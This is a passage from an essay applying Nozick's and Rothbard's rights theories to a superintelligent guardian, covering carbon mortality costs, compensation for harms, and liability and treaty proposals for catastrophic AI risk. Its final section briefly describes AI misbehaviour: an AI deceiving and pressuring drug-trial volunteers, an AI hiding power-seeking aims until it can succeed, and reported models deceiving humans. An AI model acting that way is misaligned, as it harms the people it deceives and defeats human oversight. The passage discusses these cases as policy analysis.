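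Unlike with the lake, researchers usually estimate a small average effect for every extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The economist Bressler (2021) introduced the mortality cost of carbon, the number of deaths that one additional tonne causes. His central estimate was 0.000226 deaths by 2100, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. Axios' *Study* (2021) puts that at the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans or 146.2 Nigerians. The estimate covers only deaths from temperature, not those from floods, crop failures or wars, so Bressler told State of the Planet that it might be far too low. But the bottom of his range was below zero, which would mean that an extra tonne saves lives, presumably because fewer people die of cold.

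*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) uses a newer model that runs to 2300. It gives one death for every 7,309 tonnes emitted if people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer, and one for every 2,542 tonnes if they don't. If the lifetime emissions of N average Americans cause one death, an average American household of four accounts for 4/N of a death.

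| Estimate | Tonnes per death | American lifetimes per death | Deaths from the lifetime emissions of a household of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 model, deaths to 2100 | 4,434 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 2025 model, vulnerability to heat falls | 7,309 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| 2025 model, vulnerability stays the same | 2,542 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On the lowest of these estimates, and assuming people live eighty years, the household emits about 64 tonnes a year and causes a death every 114 years. A year of its ordinary life does nearly 9,000 times the expected harm of the Sunday drive that gave McCarthy's Jones a one-in-a-million chance of dying. But the risk is spread over eight billion people, so each person's chance of dying from it is about one in a trillion.

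Together these contributions kill many people. Insurance Journal's *Global Warming Could Kill 83 Million People by Turn of Next Century* (2021) reports that holding warming to 2.4°C by 2100, instead of 3.4°C, could save 74 million lives. Bressler told people not to take their own share "too personally", because large-scale policy matters more. That is sensible advice for a family, but a guardian that can act only against individual aggressors can't follow it, because it has no authority to make climate policy.

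Carbon emissions also lack the give and take that Bramwell described between neighbours. In Bressler's newer model, 83 per cent of the deaths are in low and lower-middle-income countries, and ProPublica reports that the United States will suffer at most 1 per cent of them. About half of the deaths occur more than a century after the emission. An American who puts up with his neighbour's exhaust gets the same tolerance in return, but a farmer in Niger in 2150 will have received nothing from either of them in return for the harm he bears.

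### When the guardian can trace the smoke

Under Rothbard's rules, pollution victims usually lose because they can't prove who hurt them. The Mises Institute applies these rules to a woman in Fort Lauderdale whose garden has flooded. If Chevron caused 3.5 per cent of the climate change responsible, it should pay 3.5 per cent of the damage, but only if she can prove the connection beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers are getting better at estimating how much damage particular emissions cause. Nature Asia describes a March 2026 study which estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 had caused $180 of damage worldwide by 2020 and will cause another $1,840 by 2100. It puts the future damage from taking one long-haul flight a year over the past decade at about $25,000.

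A superintelligence might know how much of the soot in a child's lungs came from each lorry that passed her school, and how much that soot shortened her life. It might still be unable to link a particular tonne of carbon to a particular death in 2150, but Rothbard's rule requires proof only of each polluter's share of the damage. His demands for proof would then protect hardly any polluters, because they protect a polluter only when evidence is missing.

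Without that defence, Rothbard's position is again close to the outright ban of 1970, and his insistence on suing only the person who did the polluting makes the result harsher. In a case about exhaust, he held that the car's owner is guilty, not its manufacturer. Everyone who drives, flies or heats a house would therefore be an aggressor. If each of eight billion people slightly harms all the others, about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> small violations are happening at once, and the guardian would add to them if it burned any fuel to stop them.

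A superintelligence might reply that people have already agreed to this pollution. Friedman suggests that by breathing and switching on lights we implicitly permit others to do the same. But by that reasoning, a woman who cooks on a small stove has agreed to other people's small stoves, not to their private jets. The superintelligence could ask everyone on Earth directly, but under the strict rule a fire needs the consent of every person it might affect, so one person could veto every fire. Waiting for complaints wouldn't help much either, because Rothbard lets only the victim or her heirs bring a case, and many victims of today's carbon emissions aren't alive yet to complain or to forgive anyone.

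Human judges faced a smaller version of this problem and changed the law. *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism* recounts how American courts in the early nineteenth century blocked private suits over harms that affected a whole community, and stopped holding people liable for damage they had taken reasonable care to avoid. Industrial civilisation would have been "basically impossible" if the courts had let anyone stop any pollution, however slight.

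A guardian's designers could similarly let people pollute if they pay for the damage, or they could cap total emissions and divide the allowance. Equal shares would leave the average Nigerian with plenty of spare allowance to sell to Americans, while shares based on past use would favour the Americans. Either division would transfer an enormous amount of wealth, and the guardian would have to enforce it against everyone who thought it unjust.

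### Competition and the races worth stopping

Smoke crosses a boundary when it enters someone's lungs, but other harms build up in the same way without an obvious crossing. Every needless course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria a slight advantage, and eventually a stranger dies of an infection that the drugs used to cure, although each patient only took pills they had bought. A driver who joins a crowded motorway and slows 2,000 people by one second each delays them by about 33 minutes in total without touching any of their cars.

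Rose (2015), in *Liberty, Property, Environmentalism*, describes the same pattern in grazing land, fisheries and the air. Someone who uses a resource that nobody owns gets the whole benefit and bears only a fraction of the damage, so people take too much. Sometimes the resource can be given an owner, who would limit its use. The motorway's owner, for example, could charge more at rush hour. But it is hard to see how anyone could own the effectiveness of penicillin.

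Other stars have no owner either, and Forethought worries that colonists racing to claim them would burn up much of what they were competing for, by using the energy of whole stars to launch more probes and push them closer to the speed of light. It isn't sure how much they could waste. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a probe's energy of motion is about 6 times the energy contained in its own mass, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 21 times. If only one of two rivals uses the higher speed, it arrives slightly earlier and gets the star, but if both do, each uses three and a half times as much energy and neither gains an advantage.

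A guardian that stops this race must not also stop ordinary competition, which leaves losers too. Rothbard gives the examples of a razor blade seller whose rival brings out a better blade, and of Jim, who is about to marry Susan when Bob wins her away. He says that neither loser has a claim, because nobody physically invaded anything. He is right about Jim, but the race for the star and the traffic jam involve no physical invasion either, so his test would permit them too.

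Looking at how each loss came about works better. The razor seller loses because his customers preferred someone else's blades, and Jim loses because Susan preferred Bob. Neither man was entitled to be chosen. The patient with the resistant infection, the drivers in the jam and the colonists who reached the star second did not lose because someone chose a rival over them. Economists similarly distinguish losses caused by price changes from losses, like those from smoke, that occur outside the market.

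This test is too broad on its own. The first farmer to plough an empty valley would fail it, because ploughing leaves less land for the second farmer and nobody chose between them. So the guardian should also consider whether nearly everyone would be better off if they all held back equally. The farmer passes this second test, because people would starve if all farmers left their land unploughed. The two rivals fail it, because if both probes kept to 99 per cent of the speed of light, the rivals would have the same chance at the star and much more energy left when they got there. The second test is also too broad on its own, since students who cram for a competitive exam would fail it. They pass the first test, because other applicants lose places only when a university chooses someone else.

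Using both tests, a guardian could restrain the probes and leave the razor sellers alone. It would still need to set a speed limit for the probes. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, a probe needs only about a fifth of the energy that it needs at 99 per cent. But because the universe is expanding, the faster probe could reach some distant galaxies that the slower one never could.

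## Allowing harm or risk in exchange for compensation

A guardian that can't prevent every whiff of smoke or slightly risky drive could allow them and require compensation. If a life is valued at £2 million, the Sunday driver owes Jones £2 for the risk, so he will drive only if the outing is worth more than that to him. The guardian doesn't have to judge the value of a drive in the country, which McCarthy's theory would require it to do.

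Sobel calls this arrangement "cross and compensate". Anyone may cross a boundary without asking, as long as he leaves the owner no worse off, by her own standards, than if he hadn't crossed it. Nozick tentatively adds that the owner must take reasonable precautions. Under that condition, the woman next to the bonfire can't claim compensation for coughing if she sat at an open window all afternoon.

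Sobel rejects the scheme but gives a generous account of its attractions. Minor boundary crossings require little compensation, so most of them can go ahead, while serious ones soon require more compensation than they are worth. Everyone affected ends up at least as well off as before, so nobody has to suffer for the benefit of others. If you push a stranger out of the path of a bus, you owe her nothing, because she would rather be pushed than hit. The scheme also keeps part of the side constraint, since you may not cross one person's boundary without compensating her, even to stop someone else from doing the same to five others.

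### A quarry and a hundred houses

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave lawyers the standard terms for this choice in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from its owner at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, he may take or damage it without her agreement if he pays a price set by someone else, usually a court. Cross-and-compensate would apply a liability rule to everything. Existing law uses both rules, and generally protects a house with a property rule against people who want to live in it and with a liability rule against careless lorry drivers.

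Suppose that blasting would earn a quarry an extra £100,000 a year and rattle the windows of a hundred houses, and that every household would put up with it for £600. Under a property rule, the quarry needs every household's consent. If each holds out for £1,500, the total is £150,000 and the quarry doesn't blast, although a deal could have left everybody better off. Under a liability rule, the quarry blasts, pays each household £600, or £60,000 in total, and keeps £40,000.

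Courts can get the price wrong. If one of the houses belongs to a piano teacher who would need £50,000 to put up with the noise, the real cost is £109,400, which is more than the blasting is worth. A court that awarded every household £600 would still let the blasting go ahead. A guardian that knew what the noise meant to each person would charge the full amount, and the quarry would not blast. This is the best argument for putting a superintelligence in charge of compensation.

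### Why Nozick would not let people pay for every crossing

Nozick asks why a society should forbid any act if the person who does it pays full compensation. One of his answers is that full compensation gives all the gains to the person who acts. In the original quarry case, the households end up as well off as they started, and the quarry takes the whole £40,000. If you would pay up to $*n* to do something to me and I would accept as little as $*m*, we could settle on any price in between, but full compensation always fixes it at $*m*. Nozick has no theory of the fair price, but he sees no reason why one side should always get all the gains.

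Sobel thinks making the quarry pay more would easily fix this. Nozick considered paying people whatever they would have negotiated beforehand, but thought the only accurate way to find that price was to let them negotiate. A superintelligence might simulate the negotiation instead, but an accurate simulation of a hundred stubborn households would end without a deal, leaving the guardian no price to charge. The guardian could split the gain equally, giving each household £800, but it would then be enforcing its own theory of fair prices.

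Nozick's more interesting answer concerns fear. A man hears that someone slipped outside a house, broke an arm and collected $2,000, and thinks it a good bargain. Then a stranger tells him that he may break his arm in the next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does. The man will probably spend the month jumping at noises. An attacker could compensate his victim for the fear as well as the broken arm, but many other people would be just as frightened by a system that permits assault with compensation, and no particular attacker would have caused their fear. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts outright. He would treat taking a car differently, because he wouldn't fear losing his car if he knew he would be fully compensated.

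Fear of being injured is odd when the payment makes the whole package acceptable. Nozick thinks people would still be frightened even if they were offered another $500 and a machine broke the arm and did nothing else. He explains that people fear parts of a package, whatever they think of the whole. He admits that this may not be a deep reason for banning assault. People who grew up among random attacks might learn to tolerate them, and his argument would then no longer apply.

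A guardian would weaken the argument further. Nozick assumes that having to pay would not deter enough attackers to put people at ease, but a guardian that always collected payment would deter nearly everyone except the very rich. In a note, Nozick also asks whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of money. A guardian instructed to keep the cost of fear down might find tranquillisers cheaper than preventing assaults.

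Sobel objects that libertarians already leave people with many reasonable fears. A man may be terrified of falling down a well in a country where nobody has to pull him out, yet libertarians say nobody owes him anything for that fear. If compensating someone for a broken arm means that breaking it violates no right, other people's fear of having their own arms broken can't turn it into a violation. This is a good reply to someone who accepts cross-and-compensate, but many people will take it as a reason to reject it.

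No amount of money can compensate a person for some harms, such as death. Nozick suggests that people could sell, while still alive, the right to any compensation for their own deaths. Someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of being killed, whose death would lead to a £2 million payout, could sell the right to it for up to £2,000 and spend the money now. Each person might find this reasonable beforehand, though it wouldn't make up for the loss to a person who died. It wouldn't work for an accident that killed everybody, because no one would be left to compensate.

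### Why he would not always insist on consent

Nozick resists returning to a ban on every boundary crossing without prior consent, partly because people cross boundaries by accident and would feel insecure if the law punished honest mishaps. In other cases, people who plan a crossing can't get consent, even though nobody has refused it. They may not know whom it will affect, or the person affected may be deep in a jungle or spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. If finding that person would use up the whole national income, it hardly matters whether we call getting consent impossible or very expensive.

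The most efficient rule would allow an unfeared boundary crossing whenever asking first costs even a penny more than paying compensation afterwards. Nozick would allow it only if the benefits were "great enough". He admits that this is little help without some social mechanism for deciding when they are, and he never found an exact rule.

Nozick's reason for going ahead without consent mostly disappears if a guardian can contact anyone in seconds. People can still refuse, but Nozick doesn't accept refusal as an excuse for going ahead. So the better the guardian is at contacting people, the closer his rule comes to requiring consent every time, and each of the quarry's neighbours can again veto it. To keep the quarry working, the guardian would have to override people who have said no, which is much harder to defend than compensating someone whom nobody could find.

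### Paying people for what they may not do

Cross-and-compensate makes people pay those they harm or endanger, whereas Nozick's principle of compensation makes people pay someone when they forbid him to do something that only might harm them. His main example is the epileptic driver. If other people ban him from driving for their own safety, they must make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. If the taxis cost £4,000 a year and the extra safety is worth only £1,000 to everyone else, they won't pay and there will be no ban, which Nozick thinks is the right result. A guardian that could foresee the driver's seizures would need to ban him from driving only around those times, so it would owe him only a few taxi fares.

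Nozick doesn't want to reward people for dangerous behaviour. If I stop a man from playing Russian roulette on me, I owe him nothing. A factory's neighbours likewise owe its owner nothing for stopping a hazardous process if he has other ways to earn a living. Nozick therefore limits payment to people whom a ban leaves at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. He allows one far-fetched exception. If a man can enjoy himself only by playing Russian roulette on others, using a gun with 100,000 chambers, perhaps he should get something when we stop him. Under Nozick's principle, a company that the guardian forbids to build a rival superintelligence would probably get nothing, while someone who lost the use of ordinary computers would have a claim.

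Nozick considers the objection that you either have a right to forbid an act and owe nothing for doing so, or have no such right and shouldn't forbid it. He answers that you may have a right to forbid it only if you compensate the person you stop. Such a right is coherent, since many governments may take land for a railway only if they compensate the owner. Nozick also explains why you needn't pay the driver whatever he could get for agreeing not to drive. Like paying a blackmailer, this exchange is unproductive, so you owe the driver only what he loses.

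Nozick uses this principle to help justify the move from anarchy to a state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) describes how one protection agency comes to dominate a territory. The agency forbids the few people who still enforce their own rights to use methods it considers unreliable against its clients. In return, it offers them its own protection, at a reduced price if necessary. A guardian would make everyone a similar offer, and most people would benefit. But the libertarian Roy Childs complained that Nozick compensates people for the state's prohibitions with "nothing less than the State", and that nobody can decline. Warren says this isn't quite accurate, because Nozick seems to let people refuse the protection. The prohibition still applies to those who refuse, though, and Nozick seems to think the offer makes it legitimate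 anyway.

### Whether a right survives having a price

Sobel thinks cross-and-compensate conflicts with Nozick's own account of rights. Nozick says that the core of owning something is the right to decide what happens to it. If strangers may decide what happens to my arm as long as they pay, they partly own it, and Nozick makes the same complaint about theories that redistribute wealth. He also bases rights on people's ability to plan their own lives, but someone can't rely on her plans if anyone with enough money may cross her boundaries. Sobel concludes that Nozick should have either let people pay for every crossing or rejected the scheme.

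On a more sympathetic reading, Nozick saw these problems and turned to the narrower principle of compensation to avoid them. He writes that a system of paid crossings "embodies the use of persons as means". Sobel doubts that it uses anyone who ends up content. But an uninvited guest in your spare room uses what is yours even if he leaves you no worse off. If that is what troubled Nozick, he was objecting to the lack of consent, which a larger payment wouldn't fix. This reading fits his words well, but the narrower principle doesn't solve the problem, since the epileptic never agreed to stop driving. Nozick also still relied on payment to deal with pollution.

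Another tradition treats compensation as something owed after a justified harm, rather than as the price of permission to cause it. Feinberg imagined a backpacker who saves his own life by breaking into a stranger's cabin. Chapman, introducing a collection of essays on compensatory justice, reports Loren Lomasky's view that the break-in is justified but creates a moral imbalance that only compensation can put right. The danger to the backpacker's life justifies the break-in. A rich man who breaks in because he wants a nap has no such justification, but cross-and-compensate would allow it if he paid enough. A guardian that followed Lomasky would keep the rich man out, but it would have to judge how badly people needed the things they took.

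Warren argues that Nozick has quietly changed what he means by a right. At its strictest, a right is a boundary that only consent can open. Warren describes a slightly looser version that would allow three exceptions:

- helping someone who can't be asked but would surely agree, such as a passenger who has passed out on a plane;
- averting an imminent catastrophe;
- crossing one boundary to avoid another crossing, as when someone cuts across a lawn to escape an axe murderer.

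Nozick adds further exceptions for risk and compensation. Warren calls the result "restricted rights" and thinks no principle can keep the exceptions few. Rothbard had already warned that if fear of risky activities justifies force, it can justify any tyranny.

Warren finds support in Nozick's later work. In 1989 Nozick called his earlier libertarianism "seriously inadequate" and accepted taxes for public purposes. He would let people with moral objections to a policy opt out of funding it if they paid 5 per cent more towards something else. Warren sees this as Nozick widening his old exceptions. But Nozick's stated reason was the symbolic value of acting together through government, which has little to do with his earlier cases of epileptic drivers and smoke.

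Nozick's best defence is that everybody has to act on probabilities. A robber who points a gun at you hasn't shot you yet, and the gun might be a toy, but you are still allowed to knock it out of his hand. If so, Nozick and Rothbard disagree only about how much risk justifies force. Warren replies that an armed man breaking into a house has begun an aggressive act, whereas known robbers meeting for pizza have only made an aggressive act more likely. This distinction is sensible for robbers, but Warren concedes in a note that it doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous experiments.

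Smoke from a stove drifts onto other people's property without their consent. Hardly anyone who lights a stove is being aggressive in the ordinary sense, but if every such crossing is wrong, the guardian must put the stove out. The anarchist Robert Paul Wolff thought Nozick's compromise was arbitrary, but he agreed that the strict view was crazy and would turn people into "morally musclebound rights freaks", unable to lift a finger.

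The philosopher Eric Mack suggested to Warren that Nozick might start from boundaries that others may cross if they pay compensation, and then argue that most of them should be firm prohibitions. This is probably the most defensible version of Nozick's view. It explains why a guardian might forbid assault but only require compensation for smoke. It also gives up the idea that people have firm boundaries simply because they own themselves.

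### Exceptions without payment

Some left-libertarians have tried to permit ordinary activities that harm or endanger others without requiring compensation. Michael Otsuka narrows the right over one's body to a right not to be intentionally used as a means. This allows most pollution, because a factory owner doesn't use the people who breathe his smoke. Sobel replies that a man who blows up his house to build a new one, knowing that the blast will maim his neighbour, isn't using her either. A guardian that followed Otsuka's rule therefore couldn't stop him on the basis of her self-ownership.

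Sobel also attacks the exceptions in Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka's looser version of self-ownership. He argues that the exception for tiny risks would permit a state lottery that took a few people's organs, as long as each person's chance of losing them was small enough. It would also let me take a gamble that gave me a small chance of winning a prize and gave you twice that chance of losing the same amount. The exception for trivial harms would leave people with no right to keep their pens.

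The exception for unforeseeable harms seems to rest on a confusion between rights and blame. If I can see that your digger is about to crush my foot and you can't, you aren't to blame, but I still have a right to defend myself.

Sobel's own fix is to require more good from more harmful acts. An act that does *N* units of harm might, for example, have to do at least 20*N* units of good. You could then borrow someone's tennis racket without asking if you needed it to save a life, but you couldn't take her kidney. This is much more plausible than either amendment, but the guardian would have to measure the good each act does, which payment was supposed to make unnecessary.

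### Prices for eight billion people

Nozick thought a polluting activity should continue only if it could cover the cost of compensating the people it harms. If a noisier kind of aeroplane is worth having, the airline can afford to soundproof the houses near the airport and pay their owners for any value the houses still lose. This is harder to arrange when many people each lose a little. Someone who does 20 cents' worth of damage to every American does about $68 million of total damage, but nobody will sue over 20 cents. Nozick imagined lawyers who would collect such sums for the public in return for a yearly fee. For risks, he imagined central records of the risks people impose on one another, with net payments made every few months. A guardian could easily keep those records.

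The compensation owed could be very large. On the lower of Bressler's newer estimates, the carbon emissions of an average American household of four cause one death every 114 years. At £2 million a life, the household would owe about £17,500 a year. Americans together would owe about £1.5 trillion a year for carbon alone, mostly to people in poorer countries. The guardian would have to hold much of the money for victims who aren't alive yet.

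The bill would be much smaller if the guardian set compensation by what the victims would accept. A farmer in Niger might accept a risk for £10 when a Londoner would want £200. Sobel notes that, under cross-and-compensate, even raping a desperately poor woman would require less compensation than raping a rich one. Factories would also have a reason to release their smoke where people were poorest. The guardian could set the same price for everyone, but that would put a value on people's bodies that they hadn't chosen, and it would block some deals the farmer would have welcomed.

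Going by people's own preferences also gives the fussiest person enormous power. Sobel imagines a very rich man like the late Howard Hughes, who is terrified of contamination and indifferent to the benefits of industry. No payment would make him content to breathe slightly dirtier air, so under cross-and-compensate nobody may pollute the air he breathes. Eight billion people would include many like him. A superintelligence could detect people who faked this sensitivity, but people could sincerely become more sensitive if that earned them more compensation.

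A guardian that collected these payments could still count as a night watchman. Nozick's state isn't allowed to force some citizens to help others, but an American who damages a farmer's lungs owes him compensation. Rabinowitz similarly grants that public rules about risk don't by themselves make a state more than a night watchman.

In practice, though, the guardian would do far more than a police force and a court. It would have to know how bad a broken arm, a sleepless night or a lost driving licence would be for each person on Earth, and it would take money from people who had never knowingly hurt anyone. The prices it chose would matter more than most governments' budgets. If it raised the value of a life from £2 million to £4 million, it would take another £1.5 trillion a year from Americans without forbidding anything new.

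## Building technology that could kill everyone

Suppose a virologist makes a strain of flu deadlier and more contagious so she can design a vaccine against it, and a company hoping to cure cancer trains an AI more capable than any human. Both take precautions, and neither wants to hurt anyone. But if the virus escapes, or the company loses control of the AI, everyone might die.

The virus in the laboratory's freezer and the AI on the company's own computers have not yet crossed anyone's boundary in the ordinary sense. A guardian that waited for either to get out could easily be too late, so it has to decide whether building them already counts as aggression.

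The company looks better than the man with the revolver at the café in one respect, because he needs a stranger to aim at, whereas the company would be glad if nobody were at risk. In other respects it looks worse. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, it is as if the company were pointing a revolver with one bullet in a hundred chambers at everyone on Earth. Each person bears 10,000 times the risk that the Sunday driver imposes on Jones. The company also can't argue, as drivers can, that people exchange such risks fairly, because hardly anybody else is building a superintelligence.

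### The price of a 1 per cent chance

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all means 82 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. American government agencies value a life at a little more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million a life, the company would owe $820 trillion, which is roughly seven years of the world's economic output, or $100,000 a person. It would have to pay beforehand, because nobody would be alive to compensate afterwards.

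| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Total owed | Owed to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 820 million | $8,200 trillion | $1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | $820 trillion | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $8.2 trillion | $1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | $82 billion | $10 |

In the bottom row, each person bears the same risk as Jones, and a very large company could afford the bill. The figures in the top rows are probably too low, because economists estimate the value of a life from small risks. A worker who accepts an extra $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death values his life at $10 million. But he might not take $100,000 for a one-in-100 chance, and hardly anyone would take $10 million for certain death. The table also covers only people now alive. Extinction would prevent all later generations too, but people who never exist have no boundaries to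 cross, so that loss is hard to count under a rule against force.

Nobody has $820 trillion to hand out, but the company could give people shares in the AI's earnings. In the economic model behind *AI 2040*, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though governments hold AI back. Someone who expected that might think a share was worth a 1 per cent chance of death. But under cross-and-compensate, anyone who wouldn't take the risk for any sum can veto the AI. If one person in a thousand felt that way, there would be 8.2 million vetoes.

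### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge companies for such risks without collecting the money in advance. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could make anyone pay for it. A company that runs such a risk may well cause smaller accidents too, and Weil would have courts add punitive damages when they award compensation for those accidents. Courts normally award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either if the accident shows that the company was also running an uninsurable risk.

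In his example, an AI managing a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and they fall ill. The company owes them compensation. It also owes punitive damages because it was lucky that the AI revealed this fault in a drug trial rather than somewhere more dangerous.

The odds determine how large the award must be. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which makes the expected harm $82 billion, and a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same fault. If the court adds $164 billion in damages when the smaller accident happens, the company will pay an average of $82 billion. It then has as much reason to be careful as if people could sue it for causing extinction.

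The scheme stops working when the smaller accident is unlikely or extinction is too likely. If the smaller accident has only a one-in-100 chance, the award has to be $8.2 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the award has to be $820 trillion even when the smaller accident is certain. A company can lose no more than it owns, so damages beyond that point don't add to the deterrent. Weil would also make companies carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their work, but no insurer could cover sums like these. American law is another obstacle, since the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Some disasters may also come without a smaller accident first, since an AI that meant to seize power would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed.

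Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants less from the courts than Weil does. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he would keep existing civil liability, so a company that obeyed every AI regulation would still have to pay for damage it caused by failing to take proper care. A company might owe nothing for an accident that happened despite proper care, and no company would pay for an accident that killed everyone, because no one would be left to sue.

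### Consent, benefits and false alarms

The people endangered by the development of superintelligence haven't agreed to it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and ordinary people signed a statement on the subject. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that the statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." Nozick's theory demands more than this. If seven billion people voted for superintelligence, the company building it would still be endangering the other 1.2 billion without their permission.

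Nozick sometimes permits crossing people's boundaries without their consent, but this exception doesn't cover the company, because many people fear extinction and the company can't compensate them all. His theory therefore gives the guardian strong grounds for stopping the company before anything goes wrong.

The best counterargument is that the people at risk also stand to gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths. Roughly 62 million people die each year, so that is about sixteen months of deaths at the current rate. An AI that ended disease and old age two years sooner would save more lives than that.

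However, people don't benefit equally from taking this risk. A man of 85 has about a one-in-ten chance of dying in the next year, while a girl of six has about a one-in-10,000 chance. If the AI arrived a year sooner and saved them both from dying in that year, he would be accepting a 1 per cent risk to avoid a 10 per cent one, which greatly improves his odds, but she would be accepting the same risk to avoid one of only 0.01 per cent. Under Nozick's principle of the separateness of persons, no one may impose that on her for the old man's sake, however much he benefits.

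AI companies also argue that someone else will build the technology if they don't. Scher and colleagues write that Elon Musk has given this as his reason for taking part in the race. Amodei goes further and says that Anthropic's founders believed they could make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. If he is right, Anthropic resembles someone who pushes a stranger out of the path of a bus. It raises nobody's risk, so there is no special objection to what it does under Unruh's principle.

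But several companies could say the same about each other, and all could be right, because a worse competitor might replace any one that withdrew. The guardian would then find that no single company was causing the danger they jointly pose to everyone, just as no single one of the 1,200 factory owners killed the fish. A company at the front may also make the others go faster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that other companies copy the racing as well as the example.

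Another objection is that a guardian allowed to act on forecasts of doom can ban almost anything. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) points out that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and its release caused no catastrophe. This is a fair warning that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a warning about a real 1 per cent risk would look like a false alarm 99 times out of 100, and nobody would survive the other time to learn from it.

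### How likely is it?

Viruses have escaped from laboratories before, so a guardian could estimate the virologist's odds partly from past accidents. Nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence, so estimates of the risk from AI are mostly personal judgments. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, who in 2023 gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Amodei, who has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. If Amodei's estimate were for extinction, AI companies would owe every living person between $1 million and $2.5 million.

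Those estimates are for AI in general, but the guardian has to judge a particular company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, look inside them and hold them back, and that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, building AI resembles driving, and the guardian should stop only the companies that do it dangerously. Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and doubts that careful work plus moderate caution will be enough.

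Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's own models, largely for misalignment, which means that an AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and has gone unnoticed. It considers people or safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment. Readers can attach very different numbers to these words. If they mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent, there is a 2 per cent chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. If they mean 0.1 per cent and 75 per cent, the chance is 0.025 per cent, eighty times smaller. In both cases the chance of a catastrophe is lower still, since the model must also be capable of causing one.

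In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

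METR and Anthropic therefore agreed about the models that existed in July, but for different reasons, and those reasons matter for the next model. If people are safe mostly because an AI can't do much damage, every improvement in its abilities removes some of that protection. Anthropic has already raised its misalignment rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

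METR followed with two reports in November on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a lot of private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. A guardian could see this evidence unredacted, but METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. The guardian would have to interpret it too, and people who thought it had set the odds too high or too low would have no easy way to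 check, however well it had done.

### Stopping it by law

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would stop companies long before anyone knew a particular model was dangerous. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than sixteen top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

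The treaty's limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Repeating that training run would be illegal, even though the original has not killed everyone. Similarly, a guardian that didn't know what dose of a drug was fatal might forbid people to give anyone more than a quarter of a dose known to be survivable.

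According to Axios' *First look*, *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep developing AI, but gradually, and publish everything except the models. In the paper's scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by ten years.

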